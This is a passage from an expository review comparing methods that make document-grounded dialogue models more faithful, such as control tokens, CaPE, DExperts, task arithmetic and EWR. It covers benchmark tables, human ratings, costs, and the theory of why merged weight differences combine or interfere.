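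Daheim and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to this task. For control tokens, they used Rashkin's entailment and precision tokens but left out the voice token, although it had worked well on the same data. CaPE and DExperts used the same expert and anti-expert. Every method used beam search with a beam size of ten. Task arithmetic and EWR can change any fine-tuned model, so they also applied both to the model trained with control tokens, and applied EWR to the CaPE model.

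### Results on Wizard of Wikipedia

The table shows results for the smaller model, with 250 million weights, on topics that also occurred in training. Lower scores are better for the Critic (hallucination) and density (copying), and higher scores are better for Q² (faithfulness) and BLEU (overlap with the human reply).

| Method | Critic | Q² | BLEU | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.3 | 76.2 | 18.5 | 12.4 |
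| Noisy-channel reranking | 24.0 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 13.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 19.4 | 75.9 | 19.1 | 11.1 |
| EWR | 18.1 | 78.0 | 18.1 | 13.5 |
| DExperts | 14.8 | 79.6 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| CaPE | 13.2 | 78.2 | 18.8 | 11.2 |
| Control tokens | 10.3 | 83.9 | 19.5 | 13.9 |
| CaPE and EWR | 9.4 | 78.7 | 19.0 | 13.6 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 8.9 | 82.7 | 19.3 | 13.0 |
| Quark | 7.9 | 91.9 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
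| Control tokens and EWR | 5.7 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 16.3 |

Combining control tokens with EWR gave the best Critic score, while Quark had the best Q². Quark also copied the most, and heavy copying tends to raise Q². The methods' BLEU scores hardly differ.

CaPE and DExperts used the same two fine-tuned copies, but CaPE merged their weights and DExperts merged their predictions. CaPE had the better Critic score and much lower density, while DExperts was slightly ahead on Q². For the larger model, with 780 million weights, the Critic scores were 13.0 for CaPE and 17.9 for DExperts, and the Q² scores were almost equal. Running three models at once, as DExperts does, therefore brought no clear benefit over merging them.

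CaPE and DExperts also had the advantage of using both an expert and an anti-expert, while plain task arithmetic and plain EWR used only an anti-expert. Liu and colleagues had already found that an anti-expert alone worked less well for steering sentiment.

The methods ranked in much the same order on the larger model, with Critic scores from 26.7 without steering down to 7.0 for control tokens with EWR. The larger model was often no more faithful than the smaller one, which surprised Daheim and colleagues. Without steering, its Critic score was 2.4 points worse. One possible reason is that both models learned from the same human replies, and a larger model may imitate the invented anecdotes in them better.

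### Results on customer-service dialogues

The methods ranked quite differently on DSTC9, where the model answers travellers' questions from FAQ entries. This table lists the smaller model's results in the same order as before.

| Method | Critic | Q² | BLEU | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 62.3 | 18.5 | 1.73 |
| Noisy-channel reranking | 5.1 | 67.1 | 18.6 | 2.18 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.5 | 79.6 | 18.5 | 2.80 |
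| EWR | 4.3 | 78.4 | 20.0 | 3.22 |
| DExperts | 2.9 | 74.9 | 17.1 | 2.83 |
| CaPE | 2.3 | 72.5 | 17.3 | 2.63 |
| Control tokens | 5.3 | 79.8 | 17.6 | 3.30 |
| CaPE and EWR | 2.6 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 2.76 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 1.2 | 89.5 | 18.0 | 4.53 |
| Quark | 5.7 | 73.1 | 19.0 | 2.03 |
| Control tokens and EWR | 2.3 | 85.3 | 19.4 | 3.80 |

Task arithmetic had a better Critic score than EWR here, both on its own (2.5 against 4.3) and on top of control tokens (1.2 against 2.3). With the larger model, EWR did better in both cases (2.8 against 3.7 and 0.8 against 2.6). Across both datasets and model sizes, EWR had the better Critic score in five of eight comparisons. This is weak evidence that weighting by Fisher information improves on plain subtraction, particularly since the table gives a single score per method with no error bars.

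Quark, which had ranked near the top, scored just above the unsteered model on the Critic. Control tokens also had little effect on that measure. For the larger model, the Critic score only went from 6.9 to 6.8, although Q² rose by 13 points.

Daheim and colleagues suspect that the labels suit this data badly. The documents are FAQ entries, which contain both a question and an answer, and the human replies end with follow-up questions. For example, an FAQ entry might read "Are bikes allowed? Yes, bikes travel free of charge." The reply "Yes, bikes travel free of charge" has a lexical precision of 1.00. If an employee adds "Which day would suit you?", the precision falls to 6/11, or 0.55, and a classifier may no longer judge that the entry entails the whole reply. Equally faithful answers can therefore get different control tokens depending on how the reply ends.

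CaPE lost 1.2 BLEU points on DSTC9. Daheim and colleagues attribute this to the expert's small training set. DSTC9 had less data to start with, and only part of it qualified as faithful.

### What human readers found

Three graduate students rated 218 examples. They judged the unsteered model and five steered versions, all based on the smaller Flan-T5. Attributability is a percentage of replies, and cooperativeness runs from 1 to 3. A paraphrasing average of 1.19 means that 19% of the ratings were for real rephrasing and the rest for substantial copying. The third row is EWR with the added abstractiveness expert.

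| Method and dataset | Attributability | Cooperativeness | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | |
| No steering | 72.3 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| EWR, abstractive | 75.1 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| Control tokens | 85.5 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 88.8 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| Control tokens and EWR | 96.8 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Quark | 93.1 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| **DSTC9** | | | |
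| No steering | 89.7 | 2.83 | 1.71 |
| EWR, abstractive | 94.7 | 2.41 | 1.49 |
| Control tokens | 94.7 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 97.0 | 2.63 | 1.40 |
| Control tokens and EWR | 98.0 | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| Quark | 86.0 | 2.89 | 1.66 |

Control tokens with EWR gave the most attributable replies on both datasets. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the gain over the unsteered model was 24.5 points, too large for rater disagreement to explain.

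The raters agreed only moderately, so the smaller differences need more caution. The combined method's lead over Quark on Wizard of Wikipedia was 3.7 points, or about eight replies if all 218 examples came from that dataset. On DSTC9, its lead over control tokens with task arithmetic was one point. Daheim and colleagues mark this lead as statistically significant too, but it amounts to at most seven of 654 ratings. It could be significant only if almost every rating on which the two methods differed favoured EWR.

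Daheim and colleagues also write that all methods improved on the unsteered model, but in their table Quark's attributability on DSTC9 was 86.0, compared with 89.7 without steering. The difference is again about eight replies at most, so Quark may have had no real effect there. But Quark did better than the unsteered model on the automatic measures, with a slightly better Critic score and a Q² almost 11 points higher.

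On Wizard of Wikipedia, the Critic and the human raters ranked the five versions they both scored in the same order. Their percentages were also close. The Critic flagged 24.3% of the unsteered model's replies and 5.7% of the combined method's, while the raters found 27.7% and 3.2% not fully supported. Q² ranked Quark first and task arithmetic with control tokens below control tokens alone, but the raters disagreed on both points. The Critic is therefore the better guide to the Wikipedia results, though the raters saw no replies from CaPE, DExperts or reranking, so the ranking of those three depends entirely on automatic scores.

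### Faithfulness against copying and conversation

The most faithful replies were also among the least conversational. With control tokens and EWR combined, cooperativeness on Wizard of Wikipedia fell from 1.74 to 1.50. The share of ratings for real rephrasing fell from 19% to 8%, so at most 8% of the combination's ratings were for replies that were both faithful and rephrased. On DSTC9, cooperativeness fell from 2.83 to 2.50 and real rephrasing from 71% to 36%.

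Copying and faithfulness tend to rise together because any rephrasing might change the document's meaning. The precision token is also an explicit signal to use the document's words. Daheim and colleagues plotted the Critic score against the longest common subsequence, the other copying measure, and found that more faithful models clearly tended to copy more.

Cooperativeness, by contrast, probably falls because subtracting what the anti-expert learned can remove friendly remarks along with false claims. The hallucinated replies used to train it are full of opinions and personal remarks. A friendly reply to the traveller with the bicycle might likewise begin "That sounds like a lovely trip!", which no timetable supports.

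Replies can become more faithful without copying more from the document. On Wizard of Wikipedia, CaPE cut the smaller model's Critic score by almost half while density fell from 12.4 to 11.2, and it did much the same for the larger model. Task arithmetic also lowered density for the smaller model. Density grows with reply length, so shorter replies could explain part of the drop, but Daheim and colleagues do not report lengths. CaPE still looks like the best compromise in the Wikipedia results, though human ratings of its replies would have been useful.

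The larger model's results suggest that EWR sometimes makes the model copy more without making it more faithful. Token F1 in this table measures word overlap with the document.

| Larger model, Wizard of Wikipedia | Critic | Q² | BLEU | Density | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 16.7 | 80.2 | 19.1 | 12.6 | 77.8 |
| EWR | 16.9 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 7.2 | 84.3 | 19.2 | 13.0 | 80.6 |
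| Control tokens and EWR | 7.0 | 85.8 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 86.8 |

In each pair, the two methods are about equally faithful according to the Critic, but EWR copies more and has a lower BLEU. EWR's clearest advantage is in word overlap, which rises with copying. Daheim and colleagues criticize task arithmetic because it often fails to increase overlap with the document, measured by token F1 and BERTScore, compared with the model it starts from. That criticism is much weaker when the extra overlap comes from copying.

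The human ratings of the smaller model are more favourable to EWR. Added to control tokens, EWR reached an attributability of 96.8, compared with 88.8 for task arithmetic. But task arithmetic has an adjustable factor, and a higher value might have reached the same level. Settling this would require running both methods at many strengths and comparing them at equal faithfulness.

Daheim and colleagues ran such tests only for EWR, using the smaller model on Wizard of Wikipedia. As they increased the weight of the hallucination anti-expert, the Critic score improved steadily over a wide range, BLEU fell slightly and density rose. A user can therefore choose how faithful the model is, and small errors in the setting do little harm. This is an advantage over the entailment token, which is either on or off.

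A second test varied the weight of the abstractiveness expert while keeping the anti-expert's weight fixed. Within one range of settings, the model was both more faithful and less extractive than the unsteered model. Outside that range, more of one improvement meant less of the other.

Human raters found only a small benefit from this double steering. On Wizard of Wikipedia, attributability rose by 2.8 points and the share of ratings for real rephrasing rose from 19% to 25%. The table marks neither change as statistically significant. Cooperativeness still fell, from 1.74 to 1.62. On DSTC9, attributability rose by 5 points, but real rephrasing fell from 71% to 49%, even though the expert was meant to increase it.

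Daheim and colleagues blame the follow-up questions in the expert's training data, which lower density without any rephrasing. Yet the abstractive version scored lowest for cooperativeness on DSTC9, at 2.41, and the top score on that scale requires a follow-up question. The data selection may still be the cause, but the model doesn't seem to have learned to ask more follow-up questions.

### Unfamiliar topics, customer reviews and clean data

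Daheim and colleagues tested task arithmetic and EWR in three further settings, again with the smaller model.

| Data and method | Critic | Q² | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wizard of Wikipedia, new topics** | | | | |
| No steering | 22.7 | 74.0 | 18.1 | 78.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 19.2 | 75.7 | 18.8 | 75.0 |
| EWR | 17.7 | 78.4 | 17.4 | 81.6 |
| **DSTC11** | | | | |
| No steering | 76.6 | 49.7 | 7.9 | 37.1 |
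| Task arithmetic | 60.0 | 51.0 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| EWR | 41.1 | 57.3 | 9.6 | 38.6 |
| **FaithDial** | | | | |
| No steering | 0.3 | 66.4 | 15.1 | 73.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.1 | 57.5 | 15.3 | 67.6 |
| EWR | 0.1 | 66.4 | 14.9 | 75.0 |

The results on new topics closely resemble those on familiar ones, so steering did not just teach the model about subjects it had seen.

The effect was largest on DSTC11, where replies draw on several customer reviews. EWR cut the Critic score from 76.6 to 41.1 and improved every other measure in the table. Unlike the larger model's results on Wikipedia, this gain can't come mainly from copied words, because token F1 rose by only 1.5 points. Even with EWR, the Critic flagged about four replies in ten. However, the Critic was trained on conversations about Wikipedia passages and may misjudge replies that summarise conflicting reviews, and no one rated these replies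 by hand.

Steering had little unfaithfulness left to remove on FaithDial, whose human replies are almost all faithful. The unsteered model already had a Critic score of 0.3, far below the 5.7 of the best steered model on Wizard of Wikipedia. The two scores come from different test data, and the Critic gives overly low scores to text in FaithDial's style, but the gap suggests that correcting the training replies may reduce unfaithfulness more than steering a model trained on bad ones. However, correcting the replies took a great deal of human work.

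Daheim and colleagues present FaithDial as another case of EWR improving faithfulness. The evidence is weak, since EWR changed the Critic score by only 0.2 points and token F1 by 1.3, and left Q² unchanged. Task arithmetic lowered Q² by almost nine points. The model had so few hallucinations to remove that subtraction mostly changed behavior that was already as intended.

### What the methods cost

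Daheim and colleagues do not report training or run times, but how they trained and ran each method allows a rough comparison. A pass means going through a training set once, and experts and anti-experts may have smaller training sets than the main model.

| Method | Training | Models in memory while replying |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | One model, ten passes over labelled data | 1 |
| Quark | One model, five passes with new samples in between | 1 |
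| Task arithmetic | Dialogue model, ten passes; anti-expert, five | 1 |
| EWR | As for task arithmetic, plus Fisher values | 1 |
| CaPE | Dialogue model, ten passes; expert and anti-expert, five each | 1 |
| DExperts | As for CaPE | 3 |
| Noisy-channel reranking | Three models | 3 |

Control tokens are the cheapest overall. They also gave the largest improvement of any single method in the Wikipedia results, apart from Quark.

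Quark makes fewer passes but has to generate text between them, which is slow. Wizard of Wikipedia has about 74,000 training replies, so one sample per prompt means generating 74,000 new replies in each round. With a beam of ten, the model would have to extend ten partial replies at each step for every new reply.

Calculating EWR's Fisher values one reply at a time is slow, and Daheim and colleagues mention a shortcut that squares the average gradient of a small batch. This changes the estimate because positive and negative gradients cancel before squaring. If two replies have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the average of the squares is 1, but the shortcut gives 0.

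Changing the strength of EWR after merging requires the original weights, the task vector and both sets of Fisher values, which together take up four times as much space as the model. These can stay on disk, since only the merged model has to run.

The extra memory for DExperts and reranking hardly matters with Flan-T5, where the total rises from 250 to 750 million weights. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the same tripling would raise memory from 140 to 420 gigabytes.

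Combining control tokens with EWR requires the preparatory work of both methods before deployment but adds almost no computation afterwards. It is a good choice for a system that answers many questions if faithfulness matters more than conversational quality.

### Conditions that favoured some methods

Daheim and colleagues tested a modified version of Quark, replacing the reward quantiles that Lu and colleagues had used with the control-token model's entailment and precision labels so that they could compare the two methods directly. This made Quark a control-token model that keeps training on its own labelled output. Lu and colleagues also repeated the sampling sixteen times in their main toxicity experiment, whereas five passes leave room for only about five rounds.

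This helps to explain Quark's results on both datasets. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the model sampled replies conditioned on high precision, then trained on those that reused the document's words. Repeating this increases copying, and Quark had the highest density. On DSTC9, where follow-up questions distort the labels, repeated training on them could improve little. A reward based on a good faithfulness measure, with a penalty for copying, might have given quite different results.

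The labels also resemble the measures used to score the replies. The entailment token and Q² rely on similar classifiers, and the precision token and token F1 both measure word overlap. Control tokens and Quark therefore had an advantage on those measures. The expert in CaPE and DExperts shared part of that advantage because it learned from replies labelled "entailed".

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the anti-expert had its own advantage in Critic scores, because the hallucinated replies it was trained on probably overlap considerably with those used to train the Critic. Human raters confirmed that control tokens, Quark and the combined methods improved faithfulness on Wikipedia topics, but no such check exists for plain task arithmetic, plain EWR or CaPE.

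Other settings limited the decoding methods. Reranking improves with more candidates, and the limit of ten often left it choosing among similar replies. Daheim and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the beam size equal to make the results comparable. Their formula for DExperts has no steering factor, which is equivalent to setting α to 1, while Liu and colleagues had used 2 to reduce toxicity. A stronger setting might have improved DExperts or made its replies less fluent.

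EWR's formula both subtracts a weighted task vector and shrinks the original weights, and the experiments don't separate these effects. A version with shuffled or uniform Fisher values would have shown whether it matters which weights change. Three members of the team later co-wrote *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, which states that computing Fisher information at a task vector "lacks theoretical justification" and that scaling the original weights differs from other merging methods.

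The largest uncertainty is the effect of model size. The two Flan-T5 models differ in size only by a factor of three, too little to show how the methods would behave on models hundreds of times larger. *CHARP* (2024), a later study of whether document-grounded models take account of the conversation so far, kept the earlier settings for consistency and again used mainly base-size models, including Flan-T5.

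Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, tested models with up to 14 billion weights but compared only methods that choose or adjust tokens during decoding. They define expressiveness as a combination of engaging with the conversation, using the document's content naturally and varying the language, so it covers both cooperativeness and rephrasing. Their tests included FaithDial and Wizard of Wikipedia.

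Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between faithfulness and diversity in these larger models. On FaithDial, the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 86.9 on one of their faithfulness measures and 31.4 for diversity when it always took the most likely token. Nucleus sampling raised diversity to 35.6 and lowered faithfulness to 79.7. Among Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the trade-off was stronger in the smaller ones. Steering a larger model towards a document may therefore reduce its conversational ability less, but Yang and colleagues did not test control tokens or weight arithmetic.

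## Why weight differences combine, and when they interfere

CaPE, task arithmetic and EWR all treat a weight difference as something that carries one behaviour and can be added or subtracted separately. This isn't guaranteed to work, because neural networks are nonlinear and the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others.

A made-up model with one weight illustrates when it is safe to assume that the effects of weight changes add up. Its output is the square of the weight, which starts at 1. Adding 0.1 to the weight raises the output by 0.21, and adding 0.2 raises it by 0.44. Making both changes raises it by 0.69, close to the sum of 0.65. If both changes are ten times as large, they raise the output by 3 and 8 separately but by 15 together, well above the sum of 11. So in this model, the effects nearly add up only when the changes are small. Fine-tuning usually changes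 weights only slightly, which led researchers to a first explanation of why task arithmetic works.

### A shared starting point

Two networks that share the first part of their training and then train separately on the same task can often be averaged without raising the loss. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* that this doesn't cover task arithmetic, because copies fine-tuned on different tasks have no common loss to keep low. Merging networks trained independently can sometimes work too, but only after reordering their neurons so that matching ones line up.

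Shared starting weights are not enough to make task vectors combine either. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) trained versions of CLIP's image network separately on eight image tasks, starting from the same random weights instead of pretrained ones. For the smallest version, the trained networks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding all eight task vectors to the starting weights gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. The property that lets task vectors combine must therefore arise during pretraining.

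### Linear behaviour and separate effects

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion should describe the result:

$$f(x;\,\theta_0 + \tau) \approx f(x;\,\theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\,\theta_0)$$

Here *f* is the network's output for an input *x*. The functions that this formula can produce form the tangent space of the network at $\theta_0$. If fine-tuned networks stayed within this space, the combined effect of two task vectors would be exactly the sum of their separate effects, which would be enough to explain task arithmetic.

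Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning CLIP in the ordinary way, then putting the resulting task vectors into the linear formula instead of the real network. If linear behaviour explained task arithmetic, the formula and the network should perform equally well. The table gives averages over the eight tasks for the smallest version of CLIP. When subtracting, the researchers used the strongest setting that kept 95% of the accuracy on ImageNet.

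| Version | Accuracy with all eight vectors added | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, real network | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linear formula | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning of the linear formula itself | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

The linear formula lost 14 points when all the vectors were added, so the real network must also be combining nonlinear effects. But the formula kept a larger share of its single-task performance, and subtracting a vector removed the corresponding task more thoroughly. Its task vectors interfered with each other less, although each one improved performance less.

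Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic requires a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector should change the output only for inputs from its own task:

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } t \\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks} \end{cases}$$

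A vector for recognising traffic signs, for example, should not change how the model reads handwritten digits, though its effect on traffic signs can be highly nonlinear. The researchers measured disentanglement by counting how often adding a second vector changed the predictions the model made with only the first. Such changes were rare close to the pretrained weights and became common once the steering factors exceeded 1. This is consistent with the experience that factors below 1 usually work best.

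Training the linear formula directly, as in the last row of the table, improves disentanglement because the vectors are then fitted to the formula instead of the real network. The advantage shrank as CLIP grew, from 5.1 points in the smallest version to 3.4 in the largest. It also doesn't carry over reliably to language. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025), linear training lowered the accuracy of the combined T5-Large model from 75.4% to 69.4%, and each training step took almost twice as long.

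The theory also explains adding a skill better than removing an unwanted behaviour from dialogue. The definition assumes that tasks have separate inputs, as traffic signs and digits do, but a hallucinated reply and a faithful one answer the same traveller and use the same timetable. Subtracting a hallucination vector is supposed to change the reply to those same inputs while leaving everything else about it as it was.

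### Linear activations

Zhou and colleagues looked at the layers inside the network. They took two copies of a pretrained model, fine-tuned on different tasks, and mixed their weights. In each layer they examined, the activations of the mixed model were nearly the same as a mixture of the two copies' activations:

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j)$$

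Here $f^{(\ell)}$ is the activations in layer $\ell$, and α lies between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues call this cross-task linearity. They found it in several kinds of image classifier and in T5 by comparing the direction and length of the activations.

This explains why adding task vectors works. The weights $\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_i + \tau_j)$ lie halfway between $\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_i$ and $\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_j$, so the combined model's activations should be close to the average of those in two models that each have one task vector at double strength. To test whether such an average is useful, Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations of two fine-tuned image models partway through the network and passed the result through the remaining layers of the pretrained model. The resulting model could do both tasks. When they used activations from only one fine-tuned model, it could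 do only that model's task.

Subtracting a task vector must move the activations about as far as adding it does, in the opposite direction, because the original weights lie halfway between $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau$ and $\theta_0 - \lambda\tau$. In effect, a weight edit is an activation shift that varies with the input.

Cross-task linearity may also explain a result from the previous section. If a language model's logits also respond linearly, then adding the weight difference between an expert and an anti-expert, as CaPE does, has about the same effect as adding the difference between their logits:

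$$f\big(\theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_E - \theta_{AE})\big) \approx z + \alpha(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

The right-hand side is the DExperts formula, which would explain why CaPE and DExperts were about equally faithful when Daheim and colleagues gave them the same expert and anti-expert. But CaPE copied much less from the document, so either the approximation is rough or the two methods ran at different effective strengths.

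It also suggests what to expect from interpolating between two models trained on different rewards. Suppose one copy of a chatbot is trained with a reward for faithfulness and another with a reward for friendliness. Averaging their weights should produce activations about halfway between theirs, so users could adjust the balance between the two qualities by changing the mixture, without further training. The replies may still not change smoothly with the mixture, because the model picks one word at a time and a small change in logits can change which word it picks.

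Longer pretraining made the activations more linear, as did fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks mattered little. These results are consistent with the failure from random weights, but they describe a pattern without fully explaining it. Zhou and colleagues also tried to derive weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity. Their proof relies on an unproven conjecture and shows only that the effects of task vectors add up, not that each effect stays confined to its own task.

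### Tasks that help or contradict each other

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which adding and subtracting task vectors works in a nonlinear model. For two tasks with merged weights $\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2$, the outcome depends on the correlation ρ between the features that decide the answer in each task. The correlation is positive if learning one task helps with the other (aligned tasks), negative if it hurts (contradictory tasks) and zero if the tasks are unrelated.

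- The merged model can do both tasks if ρ is zero or positive and λ is at least 1 − ρ plus a small constant. The more the tasks have in common, the less of the second vector the model needs.
- The merged model forgets the second task and keeps the first if the tasks are unrelated and λ is zero or negative. The same holds for contradictory tasks if λ is negative within certain limits.
- For aligned tasks, a suitable λ for forgetting exists only if ρ is small.

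In each case, a very large λ eventually damages the first task as well.

The proof covers a much simpler model than any chatbot. The model has one layer with a single attention head, and it answers yes or no depending on which of two opposite kinds of token is more common in the input. Its training starts from random weights, whereas Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that full-sized networks trained this way can't combine tasks. The theorem can therefore show which relations between tasks matter, but its thresholds for λ don't transfer to real models.

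Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a pretrained image model that had to tell odd digits from even ones. The digits were red or green, and by changing how colour went with parity, the researchers could make the two tasks unrelated, aligned or contradictory. Each cell gives the accuracy on the first and the second task at the best λ they found:

| Relation between the tasks | Aim: do both | Aim: forget the second |
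|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 91.8%, 88.4% | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6%, 92.5% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5%, 62.5% | 94.2%, 5.0% |

Since there are two possible answers, 50% is chance, so the model had completely forgotten the unrelated task. It couldn't forget the aligned task, for which the best λ was zero, meaning no subtraction. With contradictory tasks, it gave the opposite answer 95% of the time.

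A test on text gave a similar result. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's continuations and the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book, which they had not meant to remove, and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

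An anti-expert learns hallucination and good conversation from the same replies, so the two seem more like the two Harry Potter books than like unrelated tasks. This supports the idea that subtracting a hallucination vector removes friendly remarks along with false claims. However, control tokens also lowered cooperativeness, without any subtraction.

### The error in simple addition

The theories so far concern whether task vectors combine at all. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* examines how far the combined weights are from those produced by training on all the data together. The derivation is easiest to follow for a single weight θ.

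Suppose that fine-tuning on dataset *t* minimises a loss $\ell_t$ plus a penalty for moving away from the original weight, $\tfrac{1}{2}h_0(\theta - \theta_0)^2$. At the minimum, the total slope is zero, so the task vector satisfies

$$h_0\,\tau_t = -\ell_t'(\theta_t)$$

The target is the weight θ* that results from training on all the datasets at once, with the same penalty and with weighting factors $\alpha_t$. Its slope is zero too:

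$$h_0(\theta^* - \theta_0) = -\sum_t \alpha_t\,\ell_t'(\theta^*)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $\alpha_t$, adding up over the datasets and subtracting the result from the second gives the error of task arithmetic:

$$\theta^* - \Big(\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = -\frac{1}{h_0}\sum_t \alpha_t\big[\ell_t'(\theta^*) - \ell_t'(\theta_t)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the gradient mismatch. It compares the slope of each loss at the target with its slope at the separately trained weight. If the slopes are the same, simple addition is exact.

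The target is unknown, so its slope has to be estimated. A Taylor expansion does this with the curvature $h_t$, which measures how quickly the slope of $\ell_t$ changes: $\ell_t'(\theta^*) \approx \ell_t'(\theta_t) + h_t(\theta^* - \theta_t)$. Substituting this and solving for θ* gives the corrected formula:

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\,\frac{h_0 + h_t}{h_0 + \sum_s \alpha_s h_s}\,\tau_t$$

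Suppose the original weight is 0, $h_0$ is 1, and two tasks both have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. Fine-tuning on either one gives 0.9. Task arithmetic adds the two changes and gets 1.8, far above the optimum of 1, because it counts the change the tasks share twice. The corrected formula multiplies each change by 10/19 and gets about 0.95. Joint training gives exactly the same value because these losses are quadratic.

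With many weights, the curvatures become matrices, and in practice the diagonal of the Fisher information stands in for them. Several older methods then turn out to be special cases that leave something out:

| Method | Curvature of the new task's loss | Penalty for leaving the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging and task arithmetic | Ignored | The same for every weight |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | Estimated for each weight | Ignored |
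| EWR | Estimated for each weight, but at the task vector | Ignored |
| Trimming small changes | 1 for weights it keeps, 0 for the rest | Ignored |

For subtraction, the corrected formula rescales only the task vector, not the original weight. A weight that the anti-expert's training did not change therefore stays the same, whereas EWR would shrink it towards zero.

Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023), in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces*, reached a related conclusion from another direction. They write averaging and Fisher-weighted averaging as one equation,

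$$\Big(\sum_m C_m\Big)\,\theta^* = \sum_m C_m\,\theta_m$$

where the matrix $C_m$ expresses which directions in the weights matter to model *m*. Plain averaging treats all directions as equally important, and Fisher-weighted averaging uses the Fisher information. A third method, RegMean, uses the statistics of each layer's inputs. Tam and colleagues solve the equation step by step with a standard numerical method, which lets them use a fuller version of the Fisher matrix than its diagonal, at a higher computational cost. They also found that the shortcut of computing Fisher values from the labels in the data worked better for merging than the exact definition. This is some reassurance about EWR, whose Fisher estimate takes the same shortcut.

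Even the shortcut normally needs an extra pass through the training data. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* suggests avoiding this by reusing the running average of squared gradients that Adam, the most common training algorithm, already stores for each weight. These stored values can replace the separately computed Fisher values, but Adam squares the average gradient of a whole batch, so they are accurate only for small batches. Developers would also have to keep the stored values, which they often discard once training ends.

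### Testing the correction

The same paper compares the corrected formula with task arithmetic, first on sentiment. The researchers started from a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and added task vectors for four other review datasets. With all factors set to 1, task arithmetic reached an average accuracy of 91.8% and the corrected formula 94.5%. Joint training on all the data reached 95.0%. Task arithmetic reached 94.4% when the researchers used the test data to choose its best factor, so the correction mainly saves the work of tuning.

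The second test repeats the removal of hallucinations from Flan-T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia. The anti-expert was again trained on synthetic hallucinations, this time with the quadratic penalty that the derivation assumes. Lower is better for both the Critic score and the Q² error (100 minus the Q² score).

| Model and method | Critic | Q² error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **250 million weights** | | | |
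| No steering | 27.5 | 11.7 | 17.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 13.8 | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| Corrected formula | 12.8 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| **780 million weights** | | | |
| No steering | 31.5 | 12.8 | 18.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 11.8 | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Corrected formula | 8.8 | 5.0 | 18.0 |

The correction helped a little in the smaller model and clearly in the larger one. Task arithmetic itself did far better than in the 2023 comparison, halving the smaller model's Critic score where it had previously lowered it by a fifth. One plausible reason is the penalty that keeps the anti-expert close to the original model. If so, how a developer trains the anti-expert may matter more than the formula for subtracting it. The table has no measure of copying, though, so some of the improvement could come from replies that stay closer to the document's wording.

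The two methods differed little in how much they reduced toxic language. For the smallest GPT-2, task arithmetic reduced the share of toxic texts from 15.4% to 13.1%, and the corrected formula reduced it to 12.8%. The correction limited the damage to the model's general ability: perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 24.9 to 26.9, compared with 30.3 for task arithmetic. At full strength, both methods made the output degenerate, so the researchers had to lower the scaling factor. They suspect that they underestimated the original model's curvature, since they couldn't compute it on all of the model's training data.

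### Interference between task vectors

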